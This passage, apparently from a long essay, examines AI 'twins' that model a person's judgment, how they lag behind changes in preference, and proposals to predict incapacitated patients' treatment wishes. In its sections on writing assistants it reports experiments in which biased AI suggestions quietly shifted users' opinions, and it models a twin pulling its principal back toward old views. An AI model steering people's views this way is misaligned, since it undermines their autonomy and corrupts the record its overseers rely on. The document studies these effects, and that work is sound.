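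The principal also has to know which state is coming. Office workers know they will be hungry at the end of the afternoon, but the manager had no reason in 2024 to expect those two colleagues. Someone who doesn't foresee the cause of a change will predict no change, even if they are good at imagining other states.

### What people will want and how they will feel

Affective forecasting is psychologists' term for predicting how happy something, such as a new job or an illness, will make you. It differs from predicting what you will want, as people do when they choose a snack for next week. People make characteristic errors in affective forecasting. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel in which people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead with and without the operation. Those who got a transplant later reported a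 lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one.

People mispredict their future preferences partly because they underestimate how much they will adapt. They may also focus too much on the one thing the question mentions. In an example from Quartz, students expected Californians to be much happier than Midwesterners because of the weather, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. For predictions about illness, the evidence better supports underestimated adaptation as the explanation. When researchers had healthy people think carefully about adaptation, their estimates of patients' quality of life sometimes moved closer to what patients report. Having them think about the rest of life, which should correct too narrow a focus, lowered their estimates.

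Correcting a person's emotional forecasts can make a twin worse at predicting what the person it models will do. Suppose a manager offers a three-month trial because they imagine that a bad permanent hire would make them miserable for years, when in fact they would get over it in a month. The mistaken fear still drives the decision, so a twin asked to predict that decision should answer "trial". If the twin is instead asked for the manager's considered judgment, it might leave the fear out.

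### Beliefs about how people change in general

A principal who says "I won't change much" may be relying on a general belief about how much people change. Wright and colleagues compared their panel data with what Americans believe about average change between the ages of 15 and 90. Silicon Canals reports that, across all the characteristics, perceived change correlated 0.59 with net change over those years and 0.55 with the total of all the yearly ups and downs. So people have a fair idea of which characteristics change more than others.

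Personality was the main exception. In the full four-country comparison, respondents underestimated the change in all five traits by every method, but more often overestimated it for life satisfaction and self-esteem. They were judging the average person, so this doesn't measure how well people forecast their own lives. But it suggests that principals may be too quick to certify a twin of their personality in particular, because they think of personality as fixed.

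### What a principal's approval can establish

If the manager reads and approves a sample of the twin's rulings in 2024, that is good evidence that the twin matches their judgment that year, at least on cases like those in the sample. The approval can also settle whether the manager consents to the twin's use. But it is poor evidence of how well the twin will match their judgment in 2028, because the manager can compare the rulings only with the views they hold in 2024.

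People may even approve the twin that predicts their future judgments less accurately. Suppose the manager will change their view of 21 out of 100 files within two years, as in the earlier retest example, and ignore random inconsistency. A twin that keeps the manager's current views would match them on all 100 files today but only 79 in two years, while a twin that predicted every change would match them on 79 today and all 100 in two years. Asked now which twin will represent them better in two years, the manager will probably choose the first, because the 21 changes the second predicted correctly will look like mistakes.

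A principal can give more useful information than a signature. They know about plans that don't appear in the record, such as a decision to retire next spring, and they can say which views they already doubt. A forecast with a date and a probability attached ("a 30% chance that I'll have dropped the degree rule by 2027") also avoids the problem of the single best guess, and the builder can score it when the date comes. (Advance directives, in which people state their wishes for a time when they can no longer decide, raise the same difficulty without the chance to check.)

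### Whether a model could forecast better than the person

Very simple rules would have predicted people's life satisfaction more accurately than their own forecasts did. Harris and Busseri published enough averages, spreads and correlations to calculate how well different methods would have predicted the ratings people gave nine years later. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

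| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own forecast | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| The average rating, for everyone | – | 1.56 |
| The person's current rating, repeated | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Current rating, moved toward the average | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| The same, combined with a rating from nine years before | 0.57 | 1.28 |

Using a person's current rating as the prediction was more accurate than using their own forecast, and so was predicting the average for everyone. Among people with the same current rating, the forecast was almost unrelated to the later rating (a correlation of about 0.07). The methods in the last two rows have a slight advantage because their weights were fitted to the outcomes themselves, but with only one or two weights and 2,390 people, this hardly matters.

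These figures also complicate the advice to enlarge a principal's forecasts. The error would have been smallest if each predicted change had been cut to about a fifth of its size, because so many were in the wrong direction. This is true even though people in this sample predicted too little change overall.

A language model could easily apply the rules that predict better than the person does, but those rules do better mostly because they avoid the person's errors, such as too much optimism in middle age. They don't identify who will change or why. Life satisfaction is also a feeling about one's life as a whole, and people may forecast their opinions or working rules more accurately, particularly when they know what is about to happen to them.

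The 13-week study behind *HorizonBench* could test how well people predict their actual preferences. Participants made new forecasts as the weeks passed, up to 21 each per preference and about 175,000 in total. From the third survey on, they could explain any rating that differed from an earlier forecast by two points or more. Li and colleagues point out that projection bias should make forecasts flatter than the ratings people later give, but they don't report how accurate the forecasts were.

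Flatter forecasts alone would be weak evidence of bias, because uncertainty about direction and random rating errors would also produce them. Scoring three predictions of each final rating would be more informative: the participant's forecast, the participant's latest rating at the time of that forecast, and the prediction of a twin given only the surveys up to then. If the twin was more accurate than the participant's forecast but not than the latest rating, the result would show only that the twin was less prone to predict changes that never happened.

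## Updating the model as the person changes

Neither models nor people are good at predicting how a person will change, so a builder will mostly have to update a twin after the change. A new ruling from the manager is evidence of their current view, but it may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. When the manager judged the same 100 files again after two weeks, they disagreed with themselves on 15. The builder therefore has to decide how much one new answer should change the twin.

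### How much weight a new answer should get

Suppose the twin stores the manager's view of degrees as a number, such as how much a degree matters on a scale from 0 to 10. A simple rule for updating it is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new observation − old estimate)

where k lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the twin adopts the latest answer outright, and at 0 it ignores it. At 0.2, the latest answer gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on.

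Now suppose the manager's true position moves by d points every period, always in the same direction, and each observation has a random error with variance s. The twin makes up k times the gap each period, so it falls further behind until that amount equals d. The gap just before each new observation therefore settles at d/k, which is larger when k is smaller.

A larger k makes the estimate noisier. Each update keeps (1 − k)² of the variance already in the estimate and adds k² × s, so the variance settles at s × k/(2 − k). The expected squared error is this variance plus the square of the lag. With d = 0.1 and s = 1, it has the following values.

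| k | Lag | Lag squared | Noise variance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The best weight here is about 0.31. It would be about 0.46 if the manager drifted twice as fast, and 0.2 if the noise variance were four times as large. The best weight therefore differs between people, and between questions for the same person. For the many private attitudes that seem to be settled dispositions, d is close to zero and the builder should average all the answers.

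Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had this problem before language models did. The earliest model of changing tastes that Li and colleagues cite is Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009).

In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) used simulated users to measure how memory systems for AI assistants trade off adapting quickly to real changes against ignoring misleading input. A system that favoured recent statements adapted fastest, with a lag score of 2.8, but it accepted 41% of the jokes, typos and weak hints that should have changed nothing. A system that kept a fixed summary had a lag score of 7.2 and accepted 25%. The researchers' own system had a lag score of 3.4 and accepted 9%, though they had trained it on data from the same generator that produced the test.

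Their method lets different kinds of preference fade at different speeds. Without confirmation, the system's confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable value, 7 days for a preference tied to one setting, and 33 hours for a passing goal. Even the slowest rate looks too fast for a twin. It leaves less than 3% of the original confidence after a year, whereas people's broad traits correlate about 0.96 or more from one year to the next after correcting for measurement error.

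A person's judgment also doesn't always drift steadily. The manager applied the same rule about degrees for years, then changed their mind within a year. When a position jumps, n updates leave (1 − k)ⁿ of the gap, so at k = 0.2 about a third of it remains after five rulings. A builder who knew when the jump happened could temporarily raise k. A language model might be able to estimate the timing from news about the person's life, such as a new job.

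### A benchmark of unstated changes

*HorizonBench*, by Li and colleagues, tests how well models keep up when life events change simulated users' preferences. It has 4,245 questions about 360 users, each with a six-month history about as long as a 400-page book. In one example, a restaurant owner tells the assistant in September, after a breakup, that they like replies in the form of stories. Several life events follow, including a fire at the restaurant, and by November the program that generates the data has switched the owner's preference to step-by-step plans. In December the owner is nervous about a radio debate and asks for encouragement. The correct reply of the five offered is a three-step plan, and one of the others is a story, which would have suited the owner in September.

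The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing, because the researchers kept a question only if five models all got it wrong when answering without the history. Fewer than one in ten candidate questions met that condition.

This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone. But it also tends to keep questions where the reply that looks best to a model is wrong, so a model that makes poor use of the history can do worse than chance. When the researchers required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would go wrong in ordinary use.

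Changes in preference also explain little of the difficulty. The models averaged 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that had not, so they mostly struggled to find and apply preferences of either kind.

Their lean toward the outdated answer depended heavily on which model had written the conversations. In histories written by OpenAI's o3, the old preference made up 38.2% of wrong answers. In those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it made up 25.7% and 24.6%, which is about what evenly spread mistakes would produce. Nearly all of the overall excess thus comes from one of the three sets. (The excess was larger in some variants of the test. With shorter histories, in which the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the old value made up 47.7% of wrong answers.)

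The models did not follow the update rule, under which several statements of a new preference should outweigh fewer statements of the old one. The new preference appeared more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories. In two of the three sets, the models were less accurate on these histories than on those where the old preference appeared more often.

The later test of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon better isolates the effect of change. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read. The relevant conversations were those expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference.

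| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model had written from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The added sentence stated the event and the new preference. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models were not just matching words. GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong even when the change was stated, so failing to infer the change explains only some of its errors. Gemini 4 Argon came within six points of its best score by reading the full history, which suggests that the weakness varies a lot between models and may shrink.

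People could usually infer the change. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and their majority choice matched the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. But the intended answer was a language model's idea of how such an event would change someone. A real restaurant owner might still want stories after a fire. In the 13-week study of real people, large shifts in preference did not follow most events, so a twin that inferred a change from every event would often be wrong.

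### Why retrieval failed

Long histories take a lot of computation to process, so Li and colleagues also tried giving the models only ten messages chosen by software. This lowered accuracy for all five models they tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with a keyword search, about 40% with a search by meaning, and 42.8% with the ten most recent messages.

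Both kinds of search tend to miss the conversation about the life event, because it rarely resembles the question. Even a perfect search would not have solved the problem, because that conversation never mentions the new preference.

Taking notes did not help either. The researchers told the two newer models to write down any preference that had changed, and why, and then to answer from the notes alone. If a model misses a change while writing the notes, it probably no longer has the evidence when it answers.

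### Marking old entries as out of date

Another approach is to use new evidence as it arrives to decide whether old entries still hold, before anyone asks a question. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. Some changes are direct, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others result from a different change, as when someone who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg.

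The researchers tested each case in three ways. First, they asked directly whether the old fact still held. Second, they asked a question that assumed it did, to see whether the model rejected the assumption. Third, they made an everyday request that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, but that the model could answer well only if it accounted for the change. The table compares the best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with CUPMem, the researchers' memory system built around the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. In each cell, the first figure is for direct changes and the second is for knock-on changes.

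| Probe | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still commute by bike? | 92%, 69% | 91%, 89% |
| Premise resistance | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30%, 14% | 78%, 75% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71%, 55% | 32%, 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2%. When asked directly, it usually said that the cycling had stopped, but it often accepted questions that assumed the cycling continued. The manager's twin could easily make the same mistake if an employee asks it to draft a rejection "since you require a degree", because the request assumes the old rule still applies.

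LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but still answered 99% of those questions wrongly. When new evidence came in, the system often found the matching old entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating.

CUPMem has a model check related old entries whenever new evidence arrives. For each entry, the model decides whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. It also checks entries in areas that the change might affect, so if the user moves to another city, it checks what it has stored about their commute. The design raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%. It helped least with everyday requests, which are probably the most common in practice. A stronger underlying model might do better on them. The same researchers designed both the system and the test, so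 the gain may not be as large on other data.

The "unknown" label seems the most useful for a twin. After the fire, a system could mark the restaurant owner's taste for stories as unconfirmed, without guessing what had replaced it. Permanently deleting an entry can also be a mistake. If an assistant deletes the cycling because of a broken leg, it will be wrong again in the summer, when the leg has healed.

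Another reason to keep old entries is that they help answer questions about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that labels each memory as active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded, and never deletes the text. It answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. A system that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. A firm that has to explain why it rejected someone in 2022 needs the manager's old rule, even if the manager has since dropped it.

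This was an easy test because each case had only six earlier memories and the researchers supplied the links between them. Most of the advantage came from checking whether a question assumed something outdated, and accuracy fell to 83% without that check. Marking the knock-on effects made less difference to the answers (3 errors with it and 11 without), and that difference could be due to chance.

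Both tests mainly concern facts and circumstances, which a single remark can settle. If someone says they have moved to San Francisco, they no longer live in Sydney. Judgments are harder to update, because a ruling that conflicts with an earlier one may only mean the person was busy that afternoon. A system that marks the old ruling as superseded after one new ruling in effect sets k to 1. It would be safer to keep both rulings active until the principal confirms the change or repeats the new ruling.

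### When the twin writes its own evidence

All of this assumes that the principal produces the new outputs, but once a twin is in use, it produces some of them. For example, the manager may ask the twin to draft a ruling, skim the draft and send it, and the ruling is then recorded under the manager's name.

Suppose that a share q of new outputs merely repeats the twin's drafts. These outputs match the twin's existing estimate, so they correct nothing, and on average the twin makes up only k(1 − q) of the gap in each period. The lag becomes

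d / (k(1 − q))

With d = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the gap between the manager and the twin rises from 0.5 to 1.0 when half of the outputs are repeats, and to 2.5 when four in five are. If the manager sends every draft unread, the twin never catches up.

Deleting the repeats from the record doesn't shorten the lag, because they weren't changing the estimate. The manager has supplied less evidence. With half the outputs gone, the builder would have to double the weight on the rest to restore the old lag, which would make the estimate noisier.

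Labelling the drafts is still worthwhile, because a twin looks more accurate than it is when tested on its own drafts. The twin that matches the manager's view on about 67% of files after two years would appear to match about 84% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67) if half of the rulings in the next test were its own drafts. Any system that raises its confidence in a preference with each confirming ruling would also treat its own drafts as confirmation.

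An approved draft can be evidence if the manager read it carefully and would have corrected a mistake. The value of q therefore depends on how closely people check text written for them, and some evidence suggests they don't check very closely. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each writer from a rating, bullet points or a full paragraph the writer had supplied, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

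Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of the time they said this was because it expressed their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they had used it. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. In one follow-up experiment, warning people about such effects did not make them edit more, and in another, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reduce the exaggeration.

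These drafts started from an opinion the writer had just given, whereas a twin's draft would start from an older record and could be outdated as well as exaggerated. The distortions were roughly twice as large when the model had only a numerical rating instead of a full paragraph, so a principal who gives the twin a few sentences of current opinion before it drafts would probably get a more faithful result. If exaggerated drafts enter the record, the next version of the twin may learn to present the principal as more extreme and more confident. The experiment covered only one round of writing, so it is unknown whether the effect would build up.

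### Drafts that change the principal's mind

Drafts can also affect what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to argue for one side.

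People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

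Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's side. Most did not notice the slant. When the assistant's suggestions went against their own view, only 30% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The researchers made the assistant strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which few people have firm views. They also measured opinions in the same session, so the shift may not have lasted. A manager's view of degrees, formed over years of hiring, might be harder to change.

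Later work found similar shifts on more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people that again used an assistant with biased suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people beforehand or afterwards did not prevent the shift.

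*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Interviews with 19 people and data from 1,291 writing sessions showed that writers often began reading the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed what the AI had suggested. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. People also defer to AI outside writing. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and in almost none where it agreed.

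The assistants in these experiments pushed views the researchers had chosen, whereas a twin would suggest views the principal once held. The principal may slip back into those views more easily, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that agreed with them.

If a twin does pull its principal back, the gap between them will shrink even though the twin is no better at following the principal. Suppose the manager moves a share p of the gap toward the twin in each period. The gap then settles at d/(k + p). With p = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because the manager now changes by only 0.08 points a period instead of 0.1. A builder who sees a twin and its principal converge should therefore check which of them moved.

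### What the system has to ask

The record often can't show what a new output means. If the manager rejects one applicant without a degree and then offers a trial to another, they may have changed their mind, made an exception or wavered. If they send a draft unchanged, they may have agreed with it or not read it. If they start working with two colleagues who never went to university, that may or may not affect how they see the degree rule. The manager could clear up each case with a sentence similar to the one that helped the models in the *HorizonBench* test.

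Questions take up the principal's time, so the twin can't ask about everything. In Hossain and colleagues' model, asking beats any rule that never asks if the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong reply is less than the chance that the best such rule goes wrong.

In the manager's case, this allows a fair number of questions. After two years, the twin would be wrong on about 33% of files. Someone who gives the same ruling 85% of the time when asked again gives their usual answer about 92% of the time, so the manager's reply would be wrong about 8% of the time. Asking is worthwhile whenever the interruption is less than a quarter as bad as a wrong decision. That probably holds for most hiring decisions, but not for routine emails.

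Current models often fail to notice when they need to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliveries, restaurant visits and travel for simulated users whose preferences changed over time. Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on ordinary personal tasks, but 27.4 on tasks where they had to realise that information was missing and then ask the user or look it up. DeepSeek's models averaged 44.1 and 27.8. The second kind of task may also have been harder in other ways, but the analysis found that models often went ahead with incomplete information.

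For now, checking for changes in the manager's judgment on a fixed schedule is probably safer than relying on the twin to detect them. Each month, the manager could rule again on ten old files, without using the twin's drafts or seeing its answers first, and briefly note anything that had changed their thinking. Over a year, this would give 120 comparisons with the manager's earlier rulings, enough to distinguish a 30% disagreement rate from the 15% that inconsistency alone would produce.

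## Predicting the wishes of patients who can no longer decide

Updating a twin requires a principal who can still answer questions. A patient in a coma or with advanced dementia cannot, so a surrogate, usually a relative, has to make treatment decisions for them. Most surrogates are expected to follow substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made. Some ethicists have proposed that a statistical model could help surrogates do this, and more recently that a twin could.

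Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when a key decision comes up. They also describe the accepted order of standards for surrogates. Surrogates should first follow what the patient said beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating how the patient wants to be treated if they lose capacity. Without one, surrogates should infer the choice from the patient's values and past decisions. If those are unknown, they should do what is best for the patient. A twin would help with the second step, inferring the patient's choice.

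*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) describes a typical case. S, a 26-year-old married woman, has a cardiac arrest that causes severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never wrote an advance directive, and her parents and her husband are in sharp dispute over which choice she would have made.

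If a twin wrongly predicts that S would want the feeding stopped, she can't correct it, and after her death nobody can reverse the decision or find out that it was a mistake. Even a patient's recovery doesn't allow a reliable check. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that a patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one they would have given before the illness.

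Researchers test these predictions on people who can still decide. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask what treatment the person would want, and check whether a relative or a model predicts the answer. Most accuracy figures in this field come from such tests, so they measure how well a relative or a model predicts what a person says about an imagined illness. The person may choose differently when ill.

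### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

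Whether 68% is good depends on how much patients agree with each other, since always guessing the most common choice might do nearly as well. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. The average can still be 68% because some scenarios are easy, but doctors most need to know what the patient wants in the unclear cases.

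### How stable treatment choices are

Patients' own preferences also sometimes change. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. Preferences were also more stable among people who had done advance care planning, in which patients discuss their goals and wishes with health professionals.

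A later review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), covers 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and gives a very different impression. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Much of the contrast probably comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point in the study, so more patients will qualify when researchers ask more often. Suppose every patient has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Two interviews would then disagree for 18% of patients. The share who changed their answer at least once would be 41% over five interviews and 52% over seven. The share rises by about 7 percentage points per extra interview on average, which happens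 to match the rise that Murali and colleagues found across the 15 better studies.

The length of follow-up, by contrast, had no detectable effect on how much preferences changed. If patients were steadily moving to new positions, longer studies should have found more change, so their preferences seem instead to fluctuate around a fairly settled view, though fifteen studies are too few to be confident of this. Some of the changes were related to patients' mood or recent experience. In individual studies, patients who felt hopeless tended to shift toward quality of life over length of life, and those who had recently been in hospital tended to shift toward wanting to die at home.

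Short studies also find that many very ill people change their preferences. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, interviewed 104 patients whose doctors expected them to live six months at most. After one month, 81% had the same preference, but 32% changed theirs at least once during up to three months of follow-up. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Granada kept their preferences over 18 months.

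The most reassuring figures come from *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed thousands of Dutch holders of advance directives for six years. Among those who had recently experienced an event such as illness or bereavement, about 97 to 98% said their preferences were unchanged or had become stronger. But the researchers asked people whether they had changed and did not compare their answers over time. They may have underestimated how much they had changed, as the students in Molouki and colleagues' study did. People who join an association to obtain a directive also probably hold firmer views than most.

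It is unclear whether becoming ill changes what people want. Nine of the studies that Auriemma and colleagues reviewed found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences. Newer studies more often found a relationship, but its direction varied. In one, patients with poor well-being were less likely to change their preferred place of death, and in another they were more likely to. Model builders therefore have no standard correction to apply when they use records from when a patient was healthy to guide treatment after the patient becomes ill.

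### From population averages to a twin

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed proposal, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. They suggested surveying a large sample of people about hypothetical treatments and recording their age, sex, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose. For S, the model might predict that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

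According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three ways of using the estimate. Doctors and relatives could treat it as one input to their discussion. It could be a weak default that applied unless the surrogate objected, or a strong default that applied unless there was compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. A moderately accurate model might be acceptable as one input but too inaccurate for a strong default.

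The personalised version by Earp and colleagues would be a language model fine-tuned on text written by or about the patient. The best material would be medical: health records, earlier treatment decisions, questionnaires, and experiments in which people choose between outcomes. Emails, blog posts, social media, purchases and browsing histories could be added, ideally with permission the patient gave while competent. Builders could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times. They would also ask the model how strongly the patient would hold a preference and how much say the family should have. Such a model might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

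In 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on a detailed prototype, and the closest thing to a working system is simpler. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the participants' answers better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

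This is useful evidence that a model can match or beat relatives on one question. But like the conventional programs in the Stanford and Columbia studies, these models learned from other people's answers to that same question, so they couldn't help with a treatment that no survey had covered, whereas a twin is supposed to handle new questions. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, gave language models patients' values and asked for treatment recommendations, but they used simulated scenarios. Such a test can show whether a recommendation fits a list of values, but not whether it matches a real person's choice.

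An accuracy of about 70% also doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. Suppose 60 patients in 100 want resuscitation. Resuscitating everyone is right for 60 and gives 40 a treatment they didn't want. A model that is right for 70 might give 15 people unwanted resuscitation and deny it to 15 who wanted it. That is 25 fewer unwanted resuscitations but 15 more wrongful denials, so the model is an improvement only if a wrongful denial is less than about 1.7 times as bad as an unwanted resuscitation. Many people would consider a denial worse than that, since a patient who is denied resuscitation usually dies, though people who fear surviving with severe brain damage might not.

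Proponents hope that twins will do much better than 70%. Earp and colleagues cite the 85% that Park and colleagues reported in the first version of the Stanford study, and say that similar accuracy would far exceed that of most surrogates. But the 85% is normalised accuracy, while the surrogates' 68% is raw. In the later version of the study, the interview twins' raw accuracy was 69.4%. Twins may still be better than relatives, because survey questions often have more than two options and so are harder to match, but nobody has yet shown that twins predict treatment choices better.

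### What everyday writing reveals about treatment

Critics doubt that emails and posts contain much information about how someone wants to die. People present themselves selectively online and may never have written about ventilators or feeding tubes. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept that social media may mislead, but point to the other kinds of data. They add that people also try to make a good impression in formal planning conversations, for example by stressing religious or family values.

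Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the personalised predictor, which Earp and colleagues abbreviate as P4. If the record contains statements that bear on the decision, relatives and doctors should read those statements themselves. If it doesn't, the model will rely on patterns from its general training and present them in the patient's voice. Marchegiani would instead have software find the relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

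The second half of the dilemma is a real danger, since the Columbia twins' answers were closer to the underlying model's own than to those of the people they were meant to represent. The first half is less convincing, because a record can also contain many weak clues that no reader would notice. The Stanford interviews helped predict answers to survey questions even when they neither contained nor clearly implied those answers. But they didn't help predict behavior in the games played for real money, and no one knows whether a decision about life support is more like the survey questions or the games.

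A search can also miss the most revealing remark, such as a description of a grandparent's last month that never mentions treatment. Still, relatives can see when a quotation is fifteen years old or was a joke, whereas they can't tell from a twin's prediction whether it relied on such remarks. It seems sensible to use both. The family could read the quotations first and then the twin's prediction, with an estimate of how often such predictions are right.

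Sharadin argues in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that training a model to predict the next word gives no particular reason to expect it to predict medical choices, and that small changes in wording can change its answer. Earp and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle whether such predictions work. That is fair, but until someone runs those experiments, it supports building prototypes, not using them on patients.

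### Prediction and respect for autonomy

Sharadin compares using the population-based predictor to setting a criminal's sentence by the reoffending rate of their demographic group. More accuracy wouldn't remove this objection, because even a correct prediction rests on facts about other people rather than on what leads this patient to want or refuse the treatment. The personalised predictor is meant to answer the objection by drawing on the patient's own words.

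It answers only part of the objection. Funer and Hempeler follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who signs one is making a decision, much as they do when they consent to an operation. A prediction that the person would probably have signed one is only evidence about a decision they never made. So a directive that refuses a ventilator should outweigh a twin's prediction that the patient would accept one, even if its predictions are usually right.

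Earp and colleagues agree that a patient's explicit wishes come first. Their case for the predictor is strongest for patients who have left no directive and have no relatives, because the alternative may be to ignore their individual values. Some critics would rather spend the money on getting more people to write directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and that a review found no evidence that patients who planned ahead were more likely to receive care that matched their goals.

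They welcome a suggestion that would combine the two approaches, in which a twin could draft a directive while the person is still competent, and the person could correct and approve it. If the person read the draft carefully, the directive would be their own decision rather than a prediction. But the writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues rarely edited AI drafts of their own opinions, and people might check a directive about a distant illness no more closely. Sharadin also worries that systems built only for accuracy may steer people toward preferences that are easier to predict. That worry applies here because a competent person, unlike an unconscious one, can still be influenced.

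Patients may also care how others decide for them. Someone might prefer their wife's guess to a model's more accurate prediction, because they trust her or want to spare her the conflict if she disagrees with the model. The proposed predictor would estimate such preferences too, but it seems much better to ask people about these in advance.

### Old statements

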